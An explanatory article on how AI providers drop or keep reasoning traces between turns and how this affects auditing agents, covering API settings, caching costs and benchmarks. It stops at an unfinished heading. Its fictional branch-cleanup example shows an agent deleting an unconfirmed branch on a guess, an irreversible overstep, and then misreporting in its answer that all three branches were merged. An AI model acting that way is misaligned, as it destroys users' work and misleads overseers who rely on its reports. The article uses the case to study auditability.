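# Dropping reasoning traces between conversation turns, and what it means for auditing AI agents

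## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to drop one between turns?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model generates to work through a problem before it gives a visible answer, or between actions. Developers also call it chain of thought, or thinking. Models that routinely work this way are called reasoning models, and developers favour them for agents. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task by running software tools, such as a file editor or a command line, as well as replying in prose.

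Many deployed systems leave a reasoning trace out of the conversation once the user sends the next message. This is called pruning, and it means the model cannot read the trace on later calls, even if a copy is stored elsewhere. So when a user asks an agent why it did something, the model may be unable to read the reasons it wrote down earlier. Auditors have a related but different problem, because they often have access to different records than the model does.

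Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows a short trace in its developer guide *Thinking*. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model first works through three divisions (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) to get 21, then writes a reply with a heading and full sentences. Harder tasks produce much longer traces, including false starts. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In a sample usage report in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning.

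### Tokens, context and stateless calls

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are typically short words or fragments of longer ones. The model's context is everything it has available to read when it produces its next output: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and tool results. Anthropic compares the context to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text on which the model trained. The training data does not record what an agent did to a particular company's files, so the model needs that information in its context to report on it correctly.

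The context window is the maximum size of a context. According to OpenAI's *conversation state* guide, input, visible output and reasoning all count towards this limit, which was 128,000 tokens for one 2024 release of GPT-4o. A long trace therefore takes up room in the window even when nobody outside the provider sees it.

Most interfaces to these models are stateless, meaning that the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* send the full conversational history with every request. They can also write lines themselves and present them as Claude's earlier replies, and the model processes these with the rest of the history. When a model answers "I deleted it because...", it is relying on a history that someone's software assembled.

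Some providers store the conversation history for the developer. With OpenAI's Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for reasoning models, a developer can send a new message with the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI restores the rest. This saves bookkeeping, but the model still has no memory of its own, and OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input in the chain as input to the new call. Anthropic has a comparable feature in beta, but its stored threads expire much sooner, five minutes after the last request.

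A provider can also edit the conversation history after the customer sends it and before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes removals that Anthropic's servers make at this stage, while the customer's software keeps the full conversation. An auditor with a perfect copy of every request could therefore still be wrong about what the model read.

### What counts as a turn

A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as to run a command or open a file. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and sends the result back in a new call to the model, which continues from there. One instruction can lead to dozens of tool calls. Anthropic's and Google's message formats put the results under the user's role, so a raw log can seem to show the user speaking many times when they sent only one message.

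This is one reason the word "turn" is ambiguous. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* defines it most clearly. A turn runs from a user's prompt to the model's final reply, and each exchange with a tool along the way is a step. In Google's example, a user asks a Gemini model to check flight AA100 and book a taxi if the flight is late. The model checks the flight, learns of a delay, books the taxi and reports back, all in one turn made up of three requests. Under Anthropic's current rule, which is equivalent, a message containing only tool results continues the current turn, and any other user message starts a new one. But an older Anthropic page labels the return of a tool result "turn 2". In OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to models that anyone can download and run, a "sampling turn" is apparently a single run of generation.

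A user turn is one user message and everything the model does in reply, including all tool calls, until it finishes. A tool-use loop is the sequence of tool calls and results within one user turn.

Reasoning traces are commonly kept while a model is working through a series of tool calls and dropped afterward. A model that calls a tool has stopped partway through a response, so Anthropic requires developers to send the trace back with the tool's result to let the model continue from the same point. Google's Gemini 3 models reject a request that leaves out required reasoning data from the current turn, but according to Google's *Thought Signatures*, this check does not apply to earlier turns. With gpt-oss, the harness should keep the traces while the model's last output was a tool call and drop them once the model has given a final answer. With older Claude models, the traces are dropped when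 the user sends a message that is not a tool result.

Dropping reasoning between turns complicates auditing, because an agent could work for hours on one instruction with all its reasoning in context, then lose that reasoning when it receives a message asking for its reasons. But newer models from all three companies can keep earlier reasoning across user turns, and many do so by default.

### A deleted branch

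In this fictional example, a company asks an agent to tidy a code repository. Programmers keep unfinished work on branches, which are separate lines of development, and merge each branch into the main version when the work is done. A merged branch is normally safe to delete, but an unmerged one may hold the only copy of somebody's work.

The agent deletes three branches and reports success. The user then asks about one of them. Here is the whole conversation, with what the model reads when it answers that question.

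| Line | Item | Content | Trace pruned | Trace kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Delete the branches that have already been merged. | Present | Present |
| 2 | Reasoning trace | List the branches first, then check the merge status of each. | **Absent** | Present |
| 3 | Tool call | List all branches with merge status. | Present | Present |
| 4 | Tool result | search-fix: merged. new-footer: merged. payment-retry: status unavailable, last change four months ago. | Present | Present |
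| 5 | Reasoning trace | I can't confirm that payment-retry was merged. Nobody has touched it for four months, so it probably was. Delete it with the others. | **Absent** | Present |
| 6 | Tool call | Delete search-fix, new-footer and payment-retry. | Present | Present |
| 7 | Tool result | Three branches deleted. | Present | Present |
| 8 | Visible answer | I removed three merged branches. | Present | Present |
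| 9 | Follow-up question | Why did you delete payment-retry? | Present | Present |

Anthropic shows a similar before-and-after example for a question about the weather in Paris. On the older Claude models, the conversation is "processed as if the thinking blocks were never there". No marker replaces the removed text, so the pruned version gives the later model no sign that line 5 existed.

Line 4 of the pruned version still shows that the merge status was unavailable, so a model working from it could correctly report that nothing in the record confirms the merge. But the model couldn't tell whether the agent overlooked the missing status or saw it and took a chance, because the remaining lines fit both explanations equally well. A company would want to know which happened, since an oversight calls for a more prominent warning from the tool, while a deliberate risk calls for a rule that the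 agent must ask before it deletes anything unconfirmed. Line 8's unsupported claim that all three branches were merged appears in both versions, and in the pruned one it is the closest thing to an explanation of what the agent did.

### Four questions about one trace

"We keep the reasoning" can mean four things: the trace is in the context that the later model reads, the customer (the company running the agent) can read it, the customer stores a copy, or the provider stores a copy. People most often confuse storing the trace with being able to read it, because hosted models often return it in an encrypted form that the customer can keep and send back but cannot read.

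We can compare what happens to line 5, the admission that the merge was unconfirmed, when the same agent runs in five settings. The third setting has zero data retention, which means the provider does not store requests and outputs after processing them.

| Setting | In the later model's context? | Can the customer read it? | Does the customer store it? | Does the provider store it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
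| gpt-oss on the company's own machines, with full logs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss on the company's own machines, trace shown on screen and never saved | No | Yes, while it is on screen | No | No |
| OpenAI-hosted model that reads earlier turns' reasoning, under zero data retention | Yes | No | Yes, encrypted | No |
| The same hosted model, with the history held by OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
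| An older hosted model, with the history held by OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes |

The gpt-oss rows follow from the rule that the harness drops raw reasoning after a final answer, although it can keep the tool calls. The model answering the question therefore doesn't have the dropped reasoning, even if the company's engineers saved it in a log file.

In the third row, OpenAI returns the reasoning encrypted, the customer's software sends it back with the next message, and the service puts it into the model's context. The model may then answer accurately that it thought the merge was likely but could not confirm it, though nobody at the company can check that answer against the encrypted trace.

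The last two rows depend on OpenAI's own storage. OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default, unless the developer switches this off, and items attached to its longer-lived conversation objects have no 30-day limit. A customer who looks up a stored response in a dashboard won't find the raw trace, only a summary if they requested one. Storing a trace also doesn't mean the model will see it. If a model uses only the current turn's reasoning, OpenAI's service removes reasoning items from earlier turns and can report the reason as `turn_boundary`.

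### Actions, stated reasons and auditability

Auditability is how well a reviewer can later establish what an agent did, what information it used, and what reasons it stated. The definition covers only stated reasons because a trace contains the reasons the model wrote, which may or may not have produced the action.

In the branch case, the tool calls and the final confirmation show what the agent did, and the user's instruction and the branch list show what information it had. The traces and the visible answer give conflicting accounts of its reasons, because the agent admits in the trace that it is guessing but states the guess as fact in the visible answer. Pruning removes the trace and leaves the visible answer. A reviewer who finds a tidy explanation in the remaining conversation should not assume it was the only one the agent wrote.

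Records of actions tend to last longer, partly because other systems hold them too. A code-hosting service, for example, would normally log a branch deletion even if the conversation were lost. But these records may not stay in the model's context. Anthropic offers an optional setting that clears old tool results, except those from the three most recent tool uses, once the prompt passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default). The tool calls normally stay, and a placeholder marks each cleared result, so the later model can see that something is missing. Suppose the cleaning job had run for several more hours and the setting had cleared line 4. With the trace pruned as well, the model would read a command to delete payment-retry, a placeholder where the merge status used to be, and the claim that the branch was merged.

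Compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary, can remove both the actions and the reasons for them. In Anthropic's example, it shrinks a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. Under the default instructions, the model should include decisions and their rationale in the summary. A paraphrase of the guess about payment-retry might therefore remain, if the trace was still in context when the model wrote the summary and the model treated the guess as important enough to include.

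Which of these losses matters depends on how the reviewer works. Questioning the agent relies on what is in its current context. Reading the company's logs works only if the company stored the trace in a form it can read, so an encrypted copy is not enough. If neither method works, the reviewer has to ask the provider, which may still have a copy.

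## Which systems drop earlier reasoning, and which keep it?

In 2025, most reasoning models lost their earlier reasoning when the user sent a new message. By November 2026, many of the newest hosted models keep it by default. But developers can still use older models that drop it, and they can set several of the newer ones to drop it too. So a reviewer who knows only that an agent runs on Claude or GPT can't tell whether the agent could read line 5, the admission that payment-retry was unconfirmed, when the user asked about the deletion. The reviewer needs the exact model, the request settings and the history that the harness sent.

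Providers mostly agree that a model in a tool-use loop should have its reasoning in context until it finishes the task. They differ on whether to keep that reasoning after the user sends another message.

### Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic calls each piece of a reasoning trace a thinking block. In its guide for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic set out a procedure that went roughly like this:

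1. The user sends a message. Claude writes a thinking block and calls a tool.
2. The harness returns the tool's result together with the unmodified thinking block. Claude carries on with that block in context, but writes no further thinking, however many more tools it calls.
3. Claude gives its final answer.
4. The user sends another message. Anthropic's servers remove the old thinking block, and Claude writes a new one.

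Because of step 2, a long job on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only one stretch of reasoning, which the model wrote before it saw any results. Line 5 of the branch example couldn't have been a thinking block on that model, since the agent wrote it after reading the list of branches. Later Claude models can think between tool calls, so a reviewer has more reasoning to look for, and a model that drops its reasoning at step 4 loses more.

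Developers could remove old thinking themselves, but Anthropic suggested sending everything back and letting its servers filter it. Anthropic didn't charge for the blocks it removed, and it gave a formula for the space they freed:

context used = (input tokens − earlier thinking tokens) + new thinking tokens + new answer tokens

If a harness sends a history of 30,000 tokens, of which 12,000 are old thinking, Claude reads the other 18,000 and then adds its new thinking and answer. The company's own record of the request contains all 30,000 tokens.

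### Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic now divides its models into two groups. These models keep the thinking from all earlier turns by default:

- Opus, from version 4.5 onwards
- Sonnet, from version 4.6 onwards
- Haiku 5.5
- every Fable and Mythos model, including Mythos Preview

Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and every Haiku model through Haiku 4.5, keep only the thinking from the current turn. Opus 4.5 keeps thinking from earlier turns but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 drop it, so the version number alone doesn't reliably show whether a model keeps it.

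A company can switch between dropping and keeping earlier reasoning without noticing, just by changing models. If its harness already sends all thinking back, as Anthropic recommends, moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is enough to keep earlier reasoning in context. Moving an agent to a cheaper, older model may drop that reasoning, even if nothing else in the software changes.

Whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning also depends on the harness, even when keeping it is the default. Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks during a tool-use loop, but only recommends it afterwards. Outside tool use, a harness may omit the thinking from earlier turns, but it may not remove a block from between two that it keeps. A harness that discards old thinking, perhaps because it was written for the 2025 rule, prevents even the newest model from using that thinking.

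Anthropic's documentation has sometimes lagged behind its models. In a copy of its guide to context windows stored in June 2026, Anthropic still told developers that it stripped earlier thinking, with no exception for particular models. The newest model in that guide is Opus 4.6, so the text probably dates from around February 2026. Opus 4.6 is now on the list of models that keep all earlier thinking, so unless Anthropic changed the default after release, the guide was already wrong about that model. Conclusions about incidents from the first half of 2026 may therefore be wrong if they rely on that page.

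An agent can also lose reasoning in the middle of a job. If the harness turns thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's servers disable thinking for that request without returning an error, and they strip out any thinking from the current turn that the harness sent back. Anthropic advises developers to confirm that thinking was active by looking for thinking blocks in the response. However, a missing block may only mean that the model answered directly, because many Claude models can skip thinking on simple requests.

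### How developers override Anthropic's default

Developers can change the default with the `clear_thinking_20251015` setting, which is in beta and works on all supported Claude models. Its `keep` option takes either a number of recent turns or `"all"`, so a developer can make a newer model drop old thinking or an older model keep it.

The easiest mistake is to turn the setting on without giving `keep` a value. Anthropic then keeps thinking from only one turn on every model, including those, such as Opus 5.5, that would otherwise keep all of it. When the user sends a new message, that one turn is the answer Claude is about to write, so Claude reads no thinking from earlier turns, as under the 2025 rule.

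Higher numbers also need some care, because Anthropic counts the turn in progress and any turns in which Claude did no thinking. Suppose the user in the branch example writes "Thanks!" before asking about payment-retry. There are now three turns: the deletion, the reply to the thanks, and the answer in progress. This is what Claude can read when it answers:

| Value of `keep` | Turns whose thinking stays in context | Line 5 in context? |
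|---|---|---|
| Not given, or 1 | The answer in progress | No |
| 2 | The answer in progress and the reply to the thanks | No |
| 3 | All three turns | Yes |
| `"all"` | All three turns | Yes |

A few short exchanges can therefore push the important reasoning out of range, even if the whole conversation is small.

Clearing may also remove progress updates meant for the person watching the agent. On several recent models, Claude can write these short updates between tool calls, and Anthropic returns each one as a separate thinking block. If the agent had written "payment-retry has no merge status, deleting it with the others" as a progress update, the setting would presumably clear it along with the rest of the turn's thinking.

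When the setting removes something, the response includes a report of the removal. Anthropic's sample response shows three turns and 15,000 tokens cleared. Developers can also get a token count before sending a request, to compare the size of the history before and after clearing.

The harness still has the full history, so it should be able to resend the same question with `keep` set to `"all"`. A company that pruned reasoning throughout a job may therefore still be able to let the model read that reasoning when something goes wrong.

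### OpenAI before July 2026

OpenAI's first reasoning models, in 2024, discarded their reasoning between turns. In its June 2026 guide, when GPT-5.5 was its recommended model, OpenAI still told developers that a conversation kept the input and output from each step and discarded the reasoning.

The same guide had a separate instruction for models that call several tools in a row. OpenAI wanted the harness to return every reasoning item (its container for a reasoning trace), tool call and tool result since the last user message. Without this instruction, the first passage would mean that an agent lost its reasoning after every tool call. Together, the two passages describe the same basic rule that Anthropic had in 2025, which was that the model kept its reasoning during the job and lost it when the user wrote again.

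OpenAI also told developers that its systems would ignore reasoning items that weren't relevant to the developer's tools. So a developer could return every item correctly and still not know which ones the model had processed.

A harness could lose reasoning even during a job in two ways. If OpenAI wasn't storing the responses, the harness had to ask for the encrypted reasoning on each request, or it would have nothing to send back. OpenAI now returns the encrypted reasoning by default in that situation. A harness also lost reasoning between tool calls if it used the older Chat Completions API instead of the Responses API, which could carry reasoning from one call to the next.

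OpenAI has since restricted tool use through Chat Completions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't call tools through it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can do so only if the developer turns reasoning off. An agent that both reasons and uses tools on any of these four models has to use the Responses API.

### The `reasoning.context` setting

OpenAI changed the default when it released the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the release to 9 July 2026 and lists persisted reasoning, meaning earlier traces that go back into context on later turns, among the new features. Developers control it with `reasoning.context`, which has three values:

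- `current_turn` lets the model read reasoning from the active turn and leaves out reasoning from earlier ones.
- `all_turns` also puts back compatible reasoning from earlier turns, where the request has access to it.
- `auto` uses the default for the chosen model, exactly as if the developer had left the setting out.

For GPT-5.6, `auto` means `all_turns`; for earlier models, it means `current_turn`. Despite the name, neither the model nor the service decides case by case whether old reasoning would help. In the response, OpenAI always reports which of the two modes applied, so a developer who used `auto` can check.

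In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI recommends `all_turns` when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay stable, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning no longer matters. A developer could reasonably choose `current_turn` for an agent that handles a series of unrelated chores. But if someone later asks the agent to explain one of those chores, its earlier reasoning becomes relevant again.

The developer can change the setting with each request. In an example from OpenAI, the developer first asks GPT-6.1 Sol to find the likely bug in a repository, using `current_turn`, and then asks it to fix the bug and explain the change, using `all_turns`. The second request can include the reasoning from the first because the setting controls what the model reads on each request and doesn't delete anything. In the branch example, a company could run the agent with `current_turn` and switch to `all_turns`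 only to ask about payment-retry.

`all_turns` works only if the earlier reasoning items are available to the new request. The harness can provide them by pointing to the previous response, attaching the response to a stored conversation, or sending the full history itself. If it sends only the visible messages, there is no earlier reasoning for `all_turns` to include. An `all_turns` value in the response therefore confirms the mode, but doesn't prove that any earlier reasoning was in context.

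### Which OpenAI models support `all_turns`?

Outside sources differ on which models support the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, limits it to GPT-5.6 and newer. But a developer reported on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-5.4 had accepted `all_turns` (*New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*). GPT-5.2 rejected it with an error message listing only `auto` and `current_turn` as supported values.

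In its guides, OpenAI lists the GPT-5.6 family and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that support `all_turns`. It also gives the defaults before and after the July change. Earlier models use `current_turn`, and the GPT-5.6 family uses `all_turns`. The forum test doesn't contradict those defaults, because GPT-5.4 may accept `all_turns` as an undocumented option and still use `current_turn` by default.

The test is also fairly weak evidence that the option does anything on GPT-5.4, because the developer reported only that the request succeeded. A better test would check the mode reported in the response and whether the model could recall something that appeared only in its earlier reasoning. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume that a GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 agent couldn't read its reasoning from earlier user turns.

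It is less clear whether the newest models keep earlier reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-6 supports persisted reasoning, as GPT-5.6 does, but the list in the reasoning guide is narrower. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that if the model loses access to its reasoning items, its answers can get worse and it may repeat earlier work. This suggests that GPT-6.2 normally uses earlier reasoning, but the warning could also apply to reasoning within a single long job. Neither guide gives a default for `reasoning.context`.

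I suspect these models default to `all_turns`, since OpenAI describes current-turn reasoning as the default for models released before GPT-5.6. Auditors need to confirm this, which they can do by checking the response to each request.

### Google's thought signatures

Google's Gemini models return encrypted representations of their reasoning, called thought signatures, with their replies. Ordinary calls to the Gemini API are stateless, so a model has no access to its earlier thoughts unless the harness sends the signatures back.

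With Gemini 3, Google enforces the return of signatures only within the current turn. In the flight example, the harness must return the signature that came with the call to check the flight, or Google rejects the request. When the user asks a new question after Gemini has booked the taxi, the harness should send the earlier signatures again. If it leaves them out, the request still succeeds, but Gemini answers without the corresponding reasoning. Because Google checks strictly during the tool-use loop, developers could wrongly assume that an agent that runs without errors can still read its earlier reasoning when a user asks about it.

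The developer's main control is therefore the history the harness sends. Google's official libraries can send signatures back automatically when developers use their chat features. A custom harness that copies only the text of each reply is more likely to lose them.

### Models that anyone can download

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no provider sits between the harness and the model. When earlier reasoning is dropped, the chat template usually does it. This is a short piece of code that comes with the model and turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. A company can read this code to see what it leaves out.

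OpenAI's gpt-oss models write their reasoning in the analysis channel, most of their tool calls in the commentary channel, and their answer to the user in the final channel. After a final answer, the harness drops only the analysis messages. While the model is still calling tools, the harness keeps all the analysis messages written since the previous final answer.

In the branch example, lines 2 and 5 are analysis messages. They stay in context while the agent lists and deletes the branches, and drop out after it writes line 8. The tool calls in lines 3 and 6 stay in context.

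This is nearly the same as the rule for older Claude models, except that gpt-oss's reasoning is dropped after the final answer, while an older Claude model's is dropped when the user sends their next message. Suppose the user stops the agent just after line 7 and asks what it is doing. Since gpt-oss hasn't given a final answer, lines 2 and 5 stay in context for the reply. With an older Claude model, the earlier thinking is dropped because the interruption is a new user message.

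Many companies run gpt-oss through vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models. In the vLLM forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*, an automated answer says that the harness adds each piece of reasoning to the history, and that vLLM keeps it for the current turn and drops it from earlier ones. This is only a bot's summary, but it agrees with OpenAI's rule. The harness has to send the reasoning for vLLM to keep it.

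Other open-weight developers followed broadly similar rules in 2025. The January template for DeepSeek's R1 removed the reasoning from earlier replies. DeepSeek's V3.2, in December, kept the reasoning while tool results were coming in and dropped it at the next user message. Alibaba's Qwen3 also dropped it at the next user message, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, like gpt-oss, dropped it after a final answer.

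By the end of the year, some AI companies had started to support keeping earlier reasoning. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 came with a `clear_thinking` option, which developers could set to false to keep reasoning across user turns. MiniMax asked people using its M2 model to leave the thinking in the history they sent back.

These developers can change their rules with any new release, so a 2025 template is weak evidence of how a 2026 model treats old reasoning, even within the same family. Anyone auditing an open-weight agent should read the template that was on the machine when the agent ran, and ask whether the company had edited it. Anyone can remove the lines that drop old reasoning, although the model may then receive a kind of history that its developer didn't intend it to read.

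### The rules side by side

The table shows how each system behaves when the harness returns all the reasoning it received. The DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM entries are for the 2025 releases named.

| System | During a tool-use loop | After the next user message | How to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos models | Kept | Kept | Use `clear_thinking_20251015` to keep fewer turns |
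| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models; Haiku models up to 4.5 | Kept | Dropped | Use `clear_thinking_20251015` with a higher `keep` value or `"all"` |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Kept in the Responses API | Dropped | None documented; one developer reports that GPT-5.4 accepts `all_turns` |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept | Kept | Set `reasoning.context` to `current_turn` |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Kept | Can be kept; default not stated | Set `reasoning.context` |
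| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 | Kept | Probably kept; default not stated | Check `reasoning.context` in the response |
| Gemini 3 | Kept; Google rejects requests that lack required signatures | Available if the harness returns the signatures | Leave out the earlier signatures |
| gpt-oss | Kept | Dropped once the model has given a final answer | Change the harness or template |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 | Kept | Dropped | Change the template |
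| Kimi K2 Thinking | Kept | Dropped once the model has given a final answer | Change the template |
| GLM-4.7 | Kept | Dropped in the downloadable version | Set `clear_thinking` to false |

### Chat apps and finished products

These rules apply to developers who send requests to a model directly. A person using ChatGPT, the Claude app or a ready-made coding agent doesn't control those requests, and the product may not follow its model's default.

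Companies disclose much less about chat interfaces. In its guide to context windows, Anthropic says that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can use a rolling window, in which the oldest material drops out to make room for the newest. That could remove whole messages as well as reasoning. But a user can't tell from this whether Claude can still read its thinking from the previous reply, which they would need to know before asking it to explain itself.

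Anthropic has said that in its coding product, Claude Code, it used the `clear_thinking` setting with `keep` at one when users returned to a session after its cached history had expired. It did this to reduce the cost of resuming, and intended to go back to sending the full reasoning history afterwards. A user who asked the agent about its earlier work after a break could therefore have been talking to a model that normally keeps its reasoning but no longer had it.

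A company that buys a finished agent should ask the vendor which model and settings it uses, and whether either changes when a session is idle or very long. Otherwise, the company can't tell whether an explanation of an earlier action is based on the agent's recorded reasoning or on whatever else remained in the conversation.

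## Why do developers drop earlier reasoning, and what does it do to performance?

Developers drop old reasoning mainly to save money and space in the context window. Some also worry that old reasoning distracts the model or makes it repeat its mistakes. The savings can be large, but discounts for repeated input shrink them and sometimes make dropping the reasoning cost more than keeping it. Most published figures on quality concern agents in the middle of a task, where keeping the reasoning helps. There is much less evidence about how dropping it affects quality after the user sends another message.

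### Space and price

Suppose a user sends an agent 20 messages, and the agent writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning for each reply. If the harness and the provider keep all of it, the agent starts its 20th reply with 114,000 tokens of reasoning from the previous 19. That would take up about 89% of a 128,000-token window, before counting any documents or tool results, and about 11% of a million-token window.

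The bill grows faster than the context, because every call includes the whole history again. The model rereads one old trace for its second reply, two for its third, and 19 for its last:

6,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 19) = 6,000 × 190 = 1,140,000 tokens

Prices vary between models and change often, but at an assumed $5 per million input tokens, rereading the old traces costs $5.70 over the session. Pruning saves that money, but not what the customer has already paid for the model to write the traces, usually at a higher rate.

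Agents can cost much more than this, because each tool call leads to another request containing the full history. With ten requests per user message, the model rereads 11.4 million tokens of old reasoning, which costs $57.

Prompt caching reduces these costs. The provider saves its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, the discount for o4-mini is 75%. Here is the same session with that discount applied to the assumed $5 price:

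| Requests per user message | Old reasoning reread | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million tokens | $5.70 | $1.85 |
| 10 | 11.4 million tokens | $57.00 | $14.68 |

The last column is calculated using the full price the first time a trace is reused as input and a quarter of that price each time after. It excludes any fee for writing text to the cache, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's current guides both mention.

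### How pruning breaks the cache

A model computes internal values for each token in a prompt, and those values depend on all the tokens before it. A provider can therefore reuse saved values only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one. If someone removes a trace from the middle of a conversation, the provider has to reprocess everything after it, including tool results that haven't changed.

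Under the 2025 rule, the provider routinely caches the job with its reasoning, and the reasoning is then dropped at the next user message. OpenAI says in its guide for o3 and o4-mini that this prevents a full cache hit on the first call of the next turn.

Whether pruning still saves money depends on what comes after the trace. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, then runs tools that return 30,000 tokens. The provider has cached all of it at a 75% discount, and the user now asks a follow-up question.

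- If the trace stays, the model reads 36,000 tokens at a quarter of the price, which costs as much as 9,000 tokens at full price.
- If the trace goes, the provider processes the 30,000 tokens of tool results again at full price.

Pruning therefore adds the cost of 21,000 full-price tokens to this call. Each later call saves the cost of 1,500 full-price tokens, because the 6,000 pruned tokens would have been billed at a quarter of the full price. Pruning takes 14 more calls to recover the extra cost, or 44 if the discount is 90%. Keeping the reasoning is therefore cheaper for someone who asks two follow-up questions about a large set of files and then stops, but pruning is usually cheaper for an agent that runs dozens of commands after every message, even with caching.

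Keeping the reasoning from a few recent turns can be worse for the cache than keeping it from only one. When Anthropic's clearing setting keeps three turns, each new user message pushes one more old turn out of range. The cache breaks where the reasoning is cleared, so the provider has to reprocess the rest of that turn and the two after it. When the setting keeps one turn, the provider only has to reprocess the latest turn. Keeping all the reasoning avoids the problem, and Anthropic recommends this for the most cache hits.

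Pruning can also make the model repeat work, as OpenAI warns about GPT-6.2. The customer pays for the repeated reasoning as output, which typically costs several times as much per token as input. If output costs five times as much, generating a 6,000-token trace again costs as much as reading it from the cache 20 times at the 75% discount.

These costs also matter for audits, when a company may want to restore old reasoning to ask a single question. Restoring it changes the prompt, so the cache doesn't help much, but rereading a 200,000-token history at the full assumed price costs a dollar. If an agent has deleted the wrong branch, cost is a weak reason not to restore its reasoning.

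### Does old reasoning mislead the model?

Anthropic's guide to context editing tells developers that context has diminishing returns and that irrelevant material makes the model less focused. A reasoning trace can contain a lot of irrelevant material, such as abandoned approaches and checks that found nothing. If the user in the branch example moves on to a problem with the login page, the agent's earlier reasoning about merge status is irrelevant to the new task.

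Old reasoning could also lead the model to repeat a mistake, such as the guess in line 5 that an old branch had probably been merged. If the user then asks the model to tidy a second repository and it can still read line 5, it might follow the same guess and delete other old branches. Without the trace, it would have to consider again whether the branches had been merged, and it might ask the user.

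But pruning leaves the mistake in line 8. A model given only that line has less evidence that the guess could be wrong than one also given "I can't confirm that payment-retry was merged".

The effect of dropping traces also depends on how the model was trained. If a developer trains a model on conversations without old traces, the model learns to answer follow-up questions from the visible history, and a full history is unfamiliar to it. OpenAI said developers didn't need to return old reasoning to o3 and o4-mini in ordinary conversations because it had trained the models to give their best output without it. A model trained on full histories could do worse when the traces are missing.

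For this reason, a result from one model may not apply to another. This may also be why companies changed their defaults with new model releases instead of for every model at once, although none of the three large providers has published a comparison showing this.

### What happens when a model loses its reasoning during a job

OpenAI found that returning reasoning to the model between tool calls improved performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for a model to fix, by about 3% with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI didn't say whether it tested o3 or o4-mini, how many times it ran the test, or whether it meant three percentage points or a relative gain of 3%.

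OpenAI found a somewhat larger effect with GPT-5 on Tau-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. The Decoder, citing OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, reported that GPT-5 scored 73.9% on the retail tasks through the older Chat Completions API and 78.2% through the Responses API with its earlier reasoning passed back.

In that comparison, OpenAI changed both the interface and whether the model kept its reasoning, so the kept reasoning may not account for the whole 4.3-point gain. GPT-5's generation of models drops reasoning from earlier turns by default, so the gain probably came from reasoning kept between tool calls rather than between the simulated customer's messages.

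MiniMax (2025) published the most detailed figures, for its open-weight M2 model. It ran M2 on five benchmarks, once with the earlier thinking in the history and once without it:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Thinking kept | Thinking dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software problems | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Helps a simulated customer, using tools | 87 | 64 | 23 |
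| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that take several steps and tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Carries out agent tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

M2 scored higher on all five benchmarks when it kept its earlier thinking, but MiniMax didn't report margins of error or the number of runs. The difference on SWE-bench Verified is 11 of 500 problems, which could easily be chance. The differences on τ²-Bench and BrowseComp are much too large to dismiss as chance.

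MiniMax had a practical reason to publish these figures. It had found that many developers were running M2 without passing its earlier thinking back to it, often because their interface didn't support this. It wanted them to fix the problem or use MiniMax's own service. The figures may still be right, but another group should repeat the test.

The τ²-Bench scores also seem to depend heavily on the setup. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, a DeepLearning.AI article about M2's release, reports a score of 77.2%, roughly halfway between MiniMax's two scores. The two sources may have used different test versions or settings, so the 23-point difference between MiniMax's scores is a rough estimate at best.

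MiniMax's comparison doesn't cleanly separate reasoning lost during a task from reasoning lost between user turns. SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp and GAIA normally give the agent one instruction and let it work until it has an answer, so the benefit on those tests must come from thinking that M2 kept between tool calls. In τ²-Bench, the customer replies several times, so the 23-point difference could come from reasoning lost between tool calls or between messages.

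These results are a good reason for developers to keep reasoning during a tool-use loop, as the main providers already do. They don't show what a company would lose by dropping that reasoning once the job is finished.

### What happens when the user writes again

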